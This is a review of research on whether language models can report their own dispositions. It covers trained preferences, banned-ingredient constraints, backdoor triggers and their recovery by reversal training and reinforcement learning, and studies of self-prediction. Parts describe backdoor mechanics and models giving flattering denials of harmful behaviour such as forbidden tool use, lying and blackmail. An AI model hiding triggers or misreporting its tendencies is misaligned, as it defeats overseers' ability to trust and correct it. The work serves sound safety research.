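One word such as "risky" is easy to produce by a general push in the right direction. A set of numbers is harder. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with the design that Atkinson and colleagues later adapted for Qwen, in which a model chooses for 100 characters with random preferences. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo and preferred whichever option had the higher total

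w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where x is the option's normalised value on an attribute, such as ceiling height, and w is a random weight between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

The models learned the preferences well. The weights Plunkett and colleagues inferred from new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. The models' reports of how heavily they were weighing each attribute correlated with the inferred weights at 0.54 and 0.50. When the original models were given the same questions, their reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos cannot explain the result.

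A general bias towards a particular word cannot explain the result either, because the right answer differed for each attribute and character. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They also point out that the reports concern stable traits rather than the computation behind any one answer, which limits the experiment for their purposes but makes it more relevant to dispositions.

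Still, a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for less than a third of the variation in the weights. The knowledge is also not private, since anyone with enough of the model's choices can estimate the weights, which is how the researchers knew them. And the model may have learned facts about Macbeth rather than about itself. It could have stored "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" during training and retrieved it when asked. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and say they do not know whether the models introspect.

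Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose weights had not appeared in those examples. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. The training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters for whom fine-tuning had supplied no preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. Those preferences come from the models' original training, like most of the dispositions that users care about, but they can also be guessed from common sense. A model that assumes most people like large condos will choose them for a new character and report that size matters, without consulting its own choices. More training also does not necessarily make reports more grounded. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*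 (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on a simpler reporting task could lead to causal bypassing.

The ability to report such preferences may also depend on a model's size. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, and all of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. In the models with four and eight billion parameters, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, a result the researchers could not explain.

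Whether a model can report a preference seems to depend partly on which layers training stores it in. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the 32-billion-parameter model's adapter layer by layer, they found that the version that reported accurately relied on layers five or six places earlier than the version that did not. They then restricted the training of the 14-billion-parameter model, which had reported poorly, to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports improved markedly. They suggest that a preference has to be available early enough for the parts of the network that produce words to use it. If they are right, a model could have two equally strong dispositions and be able to describe only one of them.

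### Ingredients a model will not name

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a model to follow a prohibition instead of a preference, and the model became very poor at reporting it. Agarwal had Llama 3.1 8B write recipes for 900 dishes, replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with fixed alternatives such as olive oil for butter, and trained the model on the edited recipes. No prompt mentioned a rule. When asked which ingredients it would choose for 100 new dishes, the trained model left out all five banned ingredients 90% of the time, compared with 4% before training.

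Agarwal also asked the model to list the ingredients it would use, then those a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. On the second list, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five banned ingredients before training and 0.16 after. A second version, trained with rewards for recipes without the banned ingredients, named 0.07.

The original model had no such rule to know about, so the fall from 0.48 is not a loss of self-knowledge. That model used the ingredients freely and evidently named some of them by guesswork. The important result is that the trained model followed the rule in nine dishes out of ten but could hardly state any of it. Adding 20 examples in which the model correctly listed its banned ingredients, about 2% of the training data, left the score at 0.16.

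The model's answers about other people suggest why. Before training, it included at least one banned ingredient in 93% of its answers about what a professional chef would typically use. That share fell to 36% after training on edited recipes and to 14% after training with rewards. So training had made the model less likely to write "garlic" in any context. If it had instead learned "I avoid garlic", its answers about chefs would have stayed the same.

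Agarwal argues that the model can still access the constraint, because its answers about which ingredients it would personally use matched its recipes in 87.8% of cases. Guessing from how often it omitted each ingredient would have achieved 77.4%. The 87.8% figure is hard to interpret because the model in that comparison left garlic out of only 19% of its recipes, whereas a model that nearly always avoids all five ingredients would have left it out far more often. Even a good match would be weak evidence of self-knowledge, since a model that rarely writes "garlic" will omit it both from a recipe and from a list of what it would use.

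The contrast with risk-taking favours the sceptical reading. A push towards risk makes a model more likely both to choose the risky option and to say "risk". But training a model to avoid garlic makes it harder for the model to report that tendency, because an accurate report has to contain the word it has learned not to write. The model's size could also explain the failure, since Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen models with four and eight billion parameters did not report their preferences either. Letting the model pick its banned ingredients by number from a longer list would help separate these explanations, because it could then answer without writing their names.

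## Can a model report a behaviour whose trigger is absent?

A disposition to resist a real shutdown order, unlike a general tendency to take risks, may not be active when someone asks the model about it. The closest equivalent that researchers can fully control is a backdoor, whose trigger may be as simple as an unusual word in the prompt.

Backdoors make a clean test because the researchers chose the trigger and so know what a correct report would be. They can measure the behaviour by running the model many times with and without the trigger, and they can leave the trigger out of the question so that the text doesn't reveal the answer.

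Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, define a backdoor in terms close to those of a propensity. Let c be a prompt to which the backdoor applies, such as a harmful request, and let c ⊕ s be the same prompt with the trigger s attached. Let b be the behaviour, such as complying with the request. Averaged over such prompts, a model with a backdoor satisfies

p(b | c ⊕ s) ≥ α and p(b | c) ≤ λ

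where α is much larger than λ. In one of their models, the trigger raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 14.5% to 79%. In another, it raised the rate of insecure code from 17% to 54%. They call a model's ability to name s when s is not in the prompt *backdoor self-awareness*.

### Two hundred guesses

To measure this ability, Shen and colleagues gave the model a prompt that explained what a backdoor is, described the behaviour and asked the model to inspect itself and propose one trigger. The prompt included a request of the relevant kind, without the trigger. They sampled k answers for each request and scored the overlap between each guess s′ and the true trigger:

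overlap = |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|

If we count whole words, the guess "the year 2024" and the trigger "current year 2024" share two of their four distinct words, so the overlap is 0.5. AWARENESS@k is the highest overlap among the k guesses, averaged over requests.

This score is generous because the researchers use the true trigger to pick the best guess, which the model could not do for itself. Even so, two models with seven and eight billion parameters scored 0 after ordinary fine-tuning, at every k that Shen and colleagues tried. They then gave the models *reversal training*, which adds a backwards copy of each training example, with the reply as the question and the original prompt as the answer. With 200 guesses per request, one model then scored 0.02 and the other 0.042. A model could get 0.02 by naming the trigger exactly for two requests in a hundred and missing it completely for the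 rest.

### The reversal curse

Reversal training responds to a weakness that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found in models' knowledge of ordinary facts. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When prompted with the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Similarly, a model that has learned "this trigger leads to this behaviour" may not have learned "this behaviour comes from this trigger".

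This is plausible given how the model is trained. Shen and colleagues fine-tune it to predict each word of the reply from the prompt and the reply's earlier words. The trigger is always in the prompt, so the model learns to respond to it but never has to produce it.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on facts about invented celebrities by hiding some words in each sentence and having the model reproduce the whole sentence. The model then answered 45% of reversed questions about the celebrities, compared with almost none after standard training. When they never hid the celebrity's name, so that the model never had to work it out from the rest of the sentence, the figure fell to 0%.

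*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training models on text in both directions. Betley and colleagues adapted the idea to backdoors and reported that it worked on Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. It barely worked for Shen and colleagues, who offer two reasons: their models were smaller and may not reason well enough, and their backdoors were more complex.

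The questions also differed, which may matter as much. Betley and colleagues showed the model a reply produced by the backdoor, asked for a prompt that could have led to it, and checked whether that prompt contained the trigger. Reversal training teaches the model this same step from reply to prompt. Shen and colleagues showed the model a request with no reply, so it couldn't use that learned association. Because the model, the backdoor and the question all changed, these results don't show which change caused the drop.

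Even when reversal training succeeds, the model may not be drawing on its disposition. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared a model's internal activity for a fact with its activity for the reversed fact and found them far apart. A simple classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions separately, although their test could have missed a more complicated link.

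If the same holds for backdoors, reversal training gives a model one stored association that produces the behaviour and a separate one that lets it name the trigger. This would be a case of causal bypassing, since further training could remove the behaviour while the model continued to name its old trigger.

### Rewarding triggers that work

Shen and colleagues got much better results by adding reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model reasons about what its trigger might be and proposes a candidate. The researchers attach the candidate to ten other requests and give these to a frozen copy of the poisoned model. If E is the share of the ten that produce the behaviour and L is a score between 0 and 1 that favours short triggers, the reward is

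R = (E + E × L) / 2

A one-word trigger that works eight times out of ten has E = 0.8 and L = 1, so it earns 0.8. A short trigger that never works earns nothing. The researchers calculate the reward without using the true trigger.

Before this training, models with five different backdoors scored at most 0.008 when given five guesses per request. Afterwards they scored between 0.54 and 1.00. In four of the five cases, the reward rose suddenly rather than steadily. One model first guessed "fake weight loss drug", a phrase from the request, then the correct word followed by gibberish, and finally the correct word alone.

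The lower scores partly reflect how the test measures success. One model's trigger was a character repeated ten times. It proposed the same character repeated five times, which worked but scored only about 0.55. The model that wrote insecure code proposed many ordinary phrases that also made the frozen copy write insecure code, although nobody had implanted them.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that parts of a trigger often set off a backdoor, and that one very small model responded about half the time to just one of the trigger's five tokens. The condition c in p(b | c) therefore covers more than the phrase the trainer intended. If a model reports any phrase that works, the report is a true statement about its disposition, even if the phrase differs from the one in its training data.

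### Introspection or experiment?

With the settings Shen and colleagues report, the model proposes about 8,000 candidates during training (eight for each of 100 requests, repeated ten times), and the researchers run each candidate on ten requests, for up to 80,000 runs in total. This fits Ryle's account of self-knowledge well, because the model's guesses improve through training that takes account of how a system with nearly the same weights has behaved.

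After training, the model can name the trigger when asked, without further experiments. Its answer could come from introspection, but it could equally be a description stored during training. Shen and colleagues based the reward on the behaviour of a frozen copy because the behaviour of the model in training might change. If that model lost its backdoor halfway through, it would still be rewarded for naming the trigger. Researchers could test whether the trained model's answer reflects its current behaviour by removing the backdoor and asking again.

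Rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because a model has to propose the right trigger before training can reward it. In one experiment the trigger was "SUDO", which a model might guess from general knowledge, since programmers use that word to override a computer's restrictions. In another it was "ILoveAppleJuice", which a model would be very unlikely to guess that way. The model still proposed it 13 times during a run that failed because the rewards were too scattered to reinforce it. When the researchers stored successful guesses and fed them back into training, the model learned to name the trigger.

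So the model drew on something in its weights, most likely from the reversal training. When Shen and colleagues skipped that step, reinforcement learning failed. The model trained without it also had a backdoor and could have earned the same rewards, but it had never practised writing prompts that contained the trigger. Evidently, having the disposition was not enough for a model to come up with the trigger. The successful model could draw candidates from its memory of the reversed examples, and the experiments showed which one worked.

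Bullwinkel and colleagues give further reason to suspect that such reports come from memory. They found that poisoned models, when prompted to generate text freely, often reproduce the examples that created the backdoor, including the trigger. A model that does this is reciting its training data, and need not represent the trigger as something that affects its own behaviour. The finding seems to conflict with the idea that a model never learns to produce its trigger, but the two are compatible if these models were also trained to predict the prompts.

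A trigger recovered from memory is also available to outsiders. Anyone with the training data could look it up, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered working triggers from the models alone, without knowing the behaviour in advance. Their method detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed phrase and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Shen and colleagues' trained models outdid some outside methods of finding triggers. The researchers took the model that complied with harmful requests and retrained it to ignore the triggers it had named, which cut the trigger's success rate from 79% to about 5%. Doing the same with triggers from a standard outside search left the rate above 70%. This comparison doesn't establish privileged access in Song and colleagues' sense, because it didn't hold the amount of computation equal. Shen and colleagues say their training takes considerably more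 computation than traditional defences.

Their method also assumes that someone already knows what the backdoor does. The model only has to say what triggers that behaviour, which is easier than saying whether it has any hidden behaviour at all. Models trained to report unknown behaviours tend to identify the behaviour but not its trigger. The models in *Introspection Adapters* described a covert behaviour without mentioning the cipher that triggered it, and those in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* often named the right behaviour but made up a trigger, such as a greeting in Spanish.

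### An always-active vector that the model cannot report

The risk backdoor that Wang and colleagues trained into Gemma 3 12B is a counterexample to a theory suggested by the experiments on general risk-taking. The theory is that a model can report a disposition if the vector behind it is always active.

With either a LoRA adapter or a single fixed vector, the model learned to take risks when the trigger was present and avoid them when it was absent, and it did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Yet both versions were worse at reporting a backdoor than the original model, which had none. The fixed vector was present on every prompt, including those that asked about backdoors.

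How can something constant produce behaviour that depends on a trigger? Wang and colleagues' tentative explanation involves attention heads. At the last token of the prompt, a head computes a *query* q and compares it with a *key* k at each earlier token. It copies most information from the tokens where the product q · k is largest. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activity shifts the query by some amount d, so the comparison becomes

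(q + d) · k = q · k + d · k

If d happens to match the trigger's key, the head copies information from the trigger when the trigger is present, and that information may push the model towards risky choices. Without the trigger, no key matches d and the model makes safe ones. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor stopped working when they restored the original model's queries at the last token in every layer.

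If this explanation is right, the concept of risk becomes active only after the head finds the trigger, unlike in the experiments on general risk-taking. When someone asks about risk without the trigger, part of the disposition's causal basis is active, but the activity that would help the model answer correctly is missing. A standing trace therefore doesn't guarantee a report, because the trace must also be in a form that the word-producing parts of the model can use.

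The experiment doesn't show that fixed vectors caused the failure, because the adapter also failed, and its effect can vary with the text. The questions may also have been flawed. In *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, which used the same kind of model, the original model and a control reported having a backdoor more often than the backdoored models did. A commenter on that report suggested that training a model to be safe whenever the trigger is absent might also train it to deny having a backdoor, because having one sounds unsafe.

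The researchers had already tried a version in which the model behaved normally without the trigger. In that version, the original model claimed to have a backdoor as often as the backdoored models did, so the denial theory cannot be the full explanation. But the backdoored models also learned this version much less well, which makes their failure to report the backdoor harder to interpret. The report's other candidate explanations were luck and model size.

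The later paper *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* also describes self-awareness as severely limited when a behaviour is confined to narrow triggers. But it cites Wang and colleagues' own study for this, so this statement adds no experimental support for their result.

### Behaviours that leak

The same paper provides some separate evidence from models that had received no help with reporting. The researchers asked each model 100 general questions about its behaviour, five times each, and counted the questions for which at least one answer described the hidden behaviour. The results for four versions of Gemma 4 12B were as follows.

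| Hidden behaviour | Questions with a correct report |
|---|---|
| Replying in French after a marker | 17% |
| Replying in the format of a computer terminal | 0% |
| Phrasing replies as requests for cooperation | 0% |
| Giving false answers | 39% |

The model that gave false answers was also the one whose bad behaviour had leaked, appearing even without the system prompt meant to trigger it. We would expect this if models report tendencies that are active when someone asks and miss those whose trigger is absent. The evidence is weak because the four behaviours differ in many other ways, and any chatbot might say that it sometimes gets things wrong. A better test would be to train one behaviour into several models, confine it more tightly to its trigger in some than in others, and see whether self-reports become rarer as leakage decreases.

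Supplying the trigger in the question would also test the idea. Agarwal did something comparable with the recipe model by asking every question about a particular dish, but the model could rarely state its rule. In one prompt, Agarwal told the model that training had taught it to avoid certain ingredients, and asked which common ones a typical chef would use but it would not. It named at least one banned ingredient in 19% of answers, compared with 65% for the untrained model.

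With most backdoors, however, including the trigger in the question changes what the test measures. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, any complete description of it contains the string, and so may set off the behaviour. The model would then be reporting on a trigger that is present. A trigger with a meaning at least partly avoids this problem, because a question can describe it in other words. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied such triggers, for example the year being 2028, and tried to identify the trigger from the model's internal activity, given only the behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. A shutdown order also has a meaning, so a model might be able to simulate its response to one even if it could never name an arbitrary password.

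## When a model predicts its own behaviour, does it know anything an outsider does not?

A model that correctly predicts how it would respond to a situation may have simulated its response, or it may have relied on general knowledge of how AI assistants usually behave, which an outsider could use to make the same prediction. To tell which, researchers compare the model's predictions about itself with an outsider's predictions about it. If the model does better than an outsider with the same information, it may have privileged access to its own behaviour.

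### Using a second model as the outsider

Binder and colleagues ran an influential version of this comparison in 2024. They asked a model to predict a property of its response to a hypothetical prompt, such as what the second character would be if it had to continue a list of animals. They then gave the model the prompt itself in a separate conversation and checked whether its prediction was correct. Because they asked for a property of the response, the model couldn't succeed by simply continuing the list. It also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

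Models did badly at predicting their own behaviour without training for it. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model (M1) on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a different model (M2) on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour. They then tested how well both predicted M1's behaviour on kinds of task that neither had seen in training.

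| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

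To test whether the predictions followed the model's current behaviour, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it responded to other prompts too. This training included no hypothetical questions. Where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had been repeating a stored description of itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new. Nearly two-thirds of its predictions in these cases were still wrong.

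The method failed on longer responses. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story or the length of their response. Training also did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge, or on a test of whether a model could coordinate with a copy of itself.

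Models also had no advantage in predicting their own *sycophancy*, in this case whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 76.5% of the time, so Llama's accuracy is not by itself evidence of self-knowledge.

### The similarity objection

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that M1's advantage could come from resembling itself more closely than any other model does. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a near-copy of Llama might have predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did.

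They tested 21 open-weight models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For two sentences that differed in grammar, they measured which one a model found more probable:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly its answer favoured S₁ (ΔMeta). If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches the ΔDirect of a near-identical model.

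It did not. Across 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed somewhat, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. More similar models tended to predict each other better, but after the researchers controlled for similarity, a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result, even for meaningless strings of words with no right answer.

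These experiments don't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before training. The questions were also about English rather than the model, so a model could correctly say which sentence is grammatical without considering which one it would be more likely to write.

The objection also weakens the claim that M1 has exclusive access more than the claim that its self-predictions are grounded. If M1 predicts itself by simulation, a near-copy should do almost as well, but M1's prediction could still be grounded. A close relative of Llama trained on Llama's answers would be a better outsider than GPT-4o. If Llama still predicted itself more accurately than that relative did, this would be better evidence of privileged access.

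### From single answers to rates of behaviour

Binder and colleagues asked about one response to one prompt, but a propensity is a rate across many occasions. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models could predict such rates. They used nine evaluations, which measured:

- bias in decisions about people of different race, sex and age
- sycophancy, measured by how often a model abandons a correct answer
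- accuracy on exam questions
- choosing a wrong exam answer because it earns more points
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy when a customer insists
- handing that customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die to protect a goal

Six of the twelve model entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and with reasoning off.

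Each evaluation has many conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer in that subject after a user disagrees. Blandfort and Pawar correlated the model's predicted rates with the measured ones. A model scores well if it correctly predicts, for instance, that it gives in more often on law than on chemistry. If it predicts the same rate for every subject, it scores zero.

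| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The same rates, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.28 |
| The exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
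| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

A model's plain self-report was almost useless for predicting its behaviour. Showing the model the exact items helped, but it helped just as much when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" rather than the model itself. The two results, +0.24 and +0.28, differ by an amount within the margin of error.

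The figure of +0.35 overstates the evidence against self-knowledge, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, and an average is usually less noisy than a single answer. A fairer comparison treats each model separately. A model's answers about itself correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models, so they described other models nearly as well as the model that gave them.

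In a separate comparison, the six smaller models also showed no advantage in using their own records. They predicted behaviour about equally well from their own past rates (+0.24) and from another model's (+0.25).

More capable models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the large models' plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. That interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

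### How much was there to know?

A low correlation could mean that a model lacks self-knowledge or that the measurements were noisy. If a model faces 20 questions in a subject, the number of times it gives in will vary by chance. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a *noise ceiling*, the correlation that a perfect predictor would achieve, for each model and evaluation. They dropped cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71. With the exact items, the typical self-prediction reached only 27% of its ceiling.

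A model may also behave so much like other models that there is little about itself to know. If r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is its noise ceiling, the model-specific share is

1 − (r / c)²

If r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, the share is 0.56, so a little over half of the reliable variation is specific to that model. The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models mostly do worse on the same subjects, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's policy.

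The failure to find self-knowledge about exam accuracy is therefore weak evidence that models lack it. The airline evaluation had the largest model-specific share, and self-prediction with the exact items scored only +0.11. But the model saw only the start of a long exchange with a customer, and the score was based on just seven conditions. The evaluation of biased decisions is a cleaner test, because its model-specific share was about 0.76 and the model saw everything it would see when making the decision. Asking the model about itself scored +0.26, the same as asking it about AI agents in general.

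A trace of self-knowledge may remain. After allowing for how other models behave, item-informed self-predictions still had a correlation of +0.12 with the model's own behaviour, mostly because of the bias and sycophancy evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar point out that the correlation could also reflect general knowledge about the items that the other models' behaviour did not capture.

### Flattering answers

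Asking about "you" did change the predicted rates. When models saw only a description, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour. When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. When asked about using forbidden tools, every model said it never would, and these answers were too low by 42 points on average.

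A flattering answer can be the more accurate one. When models were asked from a description how often they would choose a wrong answer for more points, their estimates were 2 percentage points too low for themselves and 31 too high for agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than their planned comparisons. It still suggests caution about any denial of harmful behaviour, since models that behaved differently all gave the same denial.

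### Training a model on its own record

Binder and colleagues had to train their models before self-prediction worked, so Blandfort and Pawar tried training too. They fine-tuned each of four models to state how often it would answer "yes" to groups of questions. They were interested in each model's tendency to say yes whatever the question, which varies a good deal between models, and measured it by comparing how often the model endorsed a behaviour when "yes" meant endorsing it and when "no" did.

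All four models became better at predicting this tendency on new kinds of question. But training on the statements also changed how the models answered the questions. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions matched its behaviour before training (a correlation of 0.95) more closely than its new behaviour (0.85).

Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour changed most. Blandfort and Pawar say that its predictions partly describe the model it used to be, but they report that those predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old (0.74), the opposite of Qwen's pattern. Its predictions may have changed to match its new behaviour, or training may have moved its behaviour towards what it had learned to say.

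The researchers also trained models as Binder and colleagues had, with 30,000 questions about single responses. Llama's accuracy on new such questions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its plain self-reports about rates of behaviour hardly improved (from +0.18 to +0.19). Three other models showed the same pattern. Learning to predict its next answer evidently doesn't teach a model how often it behaves in a certain way.

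Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this, though they did not look inside the models to test it. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain much of what determines its next answer, and training only has to connect this information to a report. But how often the model does something across many situations may not be represented anywhere while it reads a question about it. If it isn't, training can only teach the model a fact about itself, which will not help it predict other behaviours.

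### Evidence for some self-knowledge

Other experiments have found signs of self-knowledge in models without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* compared about ten models on tasks such as predicting the k-th word of their own response, for k from 1 to 10. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The comparison did not control for similarity between models, so a near-copy of a model might have predicted it as well as it predicted itself.

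Another of its tasks tested whether a model could predict what it would choose after reasoning. The researchers had the model reason through an ethical dilemma ten times and recorded how often it chose each option. They then asked it to predict its choice, without letting it reason first. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers to the dilemma were, so it seemed to anticipate that reasoning would change its answer.

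However, a model might predict the answer it would reach by reasoning without representing anything about its own tendencies. In Qwen3 32B, asking for a prediction made one layer spread its attention more widely over the text, which the researchers suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model might simply have thought more about the dilemma and given a better answer, which happened to resemble the one it reached by reasoning.

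Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked whether the wording of the questions was at fault. Many studies give models the Big Five personality questionnaire, which measures broad traits that predict specific actions poorly even in people. In addition to this questionnaire, they used questions about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. They tested 11 models under 54 combinations of settings and checked whether a model's self-reports and behaviour changed together.

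When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions worked about as well as they do for people. The average correlation was +0.40 over three tasks, while the Big Five predicted almost nothing. Putting the questions and the task in separate conversations gave very different results for different behaviours:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
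| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |

For sycophancy, the models' self-reports stayed fairly consistent between the two arrangements (0.59), but their behaviour did not (−0.02). The questionnaire seems to have influenced how they behaved while it remained in the conversation. A person can similarly make a prediction come true by forming an intention, but a model in a new conversation has no record of the intention.

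Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had clearly positive overall correlations in separate conversations. Llama's was +0.66, although its plain self-reports scored only +0.01 in Blandfort and Pawar's study. The results need not conflict, because Kocielnik and colleagues compared the same task under different settings, whereas Blandfort and Pawar compared different situations. Kocielnik and colleagues did not have an outsider predict the behaviour, so even the honesty result is not evidence of privileged access.

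Writing questions specifically for language models may not help much either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 items about habits such as needless refusals and agreeing too readily with users. Self-reports matched behaviour on only one factor, how wordy the models were.

### Tests that need no self-report

A model might know something about itself that it cannot put into words, or that training has taught it to deny. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* tests for such knowledge with the Delegate Game, which rewards a model for using it. The model can answer a hard question itself or pass it to a teammate whose ability it has seen, and it does best by passing along the questions it would get wrong.

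Eight of 11 models gained from choosing whether to answer or delegate on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on factual questions with short answers. On a measure that corrects for delegating too much or too little, most models showed some ability on both kinds of question. The correlation between choosing to answer and having been right in an earlier test never exceeded 0.32, and clues such as question length may account for part of it.

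Success in this game may depend on the model's present state. A model reading a question may have an internal signal of how sure it is of the answer, and that signal predicts whether the answer will be right, so the model doesn't need to know anything about its general record.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The researchers show the model a question it answered earlier, without showing its answer, tell it the answer was wrong and ask for a different one. To choose a different answer on purpose, the model has to work out what it said before. Several models changed their answers more often in this test than when the researchers told them the earlier answer had been lost and asked them to choose again.

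When models changed their answers, they moved to their original second choice between 44% and 73% of the time, so they were probably not choosing at random or picking an implausible option. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 became more certain of their answers during the game, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 became less certain, so those two may just have added noise to their choices. The researchers call the success limited and suspect that all but one of the models relied on some strategy other than anticipating their own answers.

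### Asking a copy

Sometimes a model needs to know what it would do if it did *not* know something. A fair decision about a loan, for instance, may require it to ignore the applicant's race. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, with eight versions of each that combined race and gender differently and a ninth that mentioned neither.

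The researchers measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", and compared it with the model's answer to the version without race or gender. The average difference was 3.85 for GPT-4.1 and 1.34 for Qwen. When the researchers asked the models to answer as they would have done without knowing the person's race and gender, the answers moved further from those the models gave when they really didn't know, and the average difference rose to 9.24 for GPT-4.1 and 5.46 for Qwen.

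Part of this error may come from the extra instruction rather than from a failed simulation, because telling the models not to discriminate also moved their answers further from the blinded ones, though by less. Even when the researchers gave the models a version of the case without race or gender and told them to consider only that version, the models could not fully set aside what they had already read. The differences were 7.25 for GPT-4.1 and 3.81 for Qwen, smaller than when the models had to imagine not knowing race or gender, but larger than with no extra instruction.

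Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked how they would have decided without knowing race or gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. The prompts they wrote often had faults, such as a pronoun that revealed the person's gender or a missing question. When the researchers gave them the copy's answer to a properly edited prompt, both models mostly adopted it, and their decisions came much closer to the blinded ones.

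The models did not always adopt the copy's verdict. In disputes between a user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted it 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased towards the user. Another possibility is that knowing which side was the user's made that side seem more convincing to the model.

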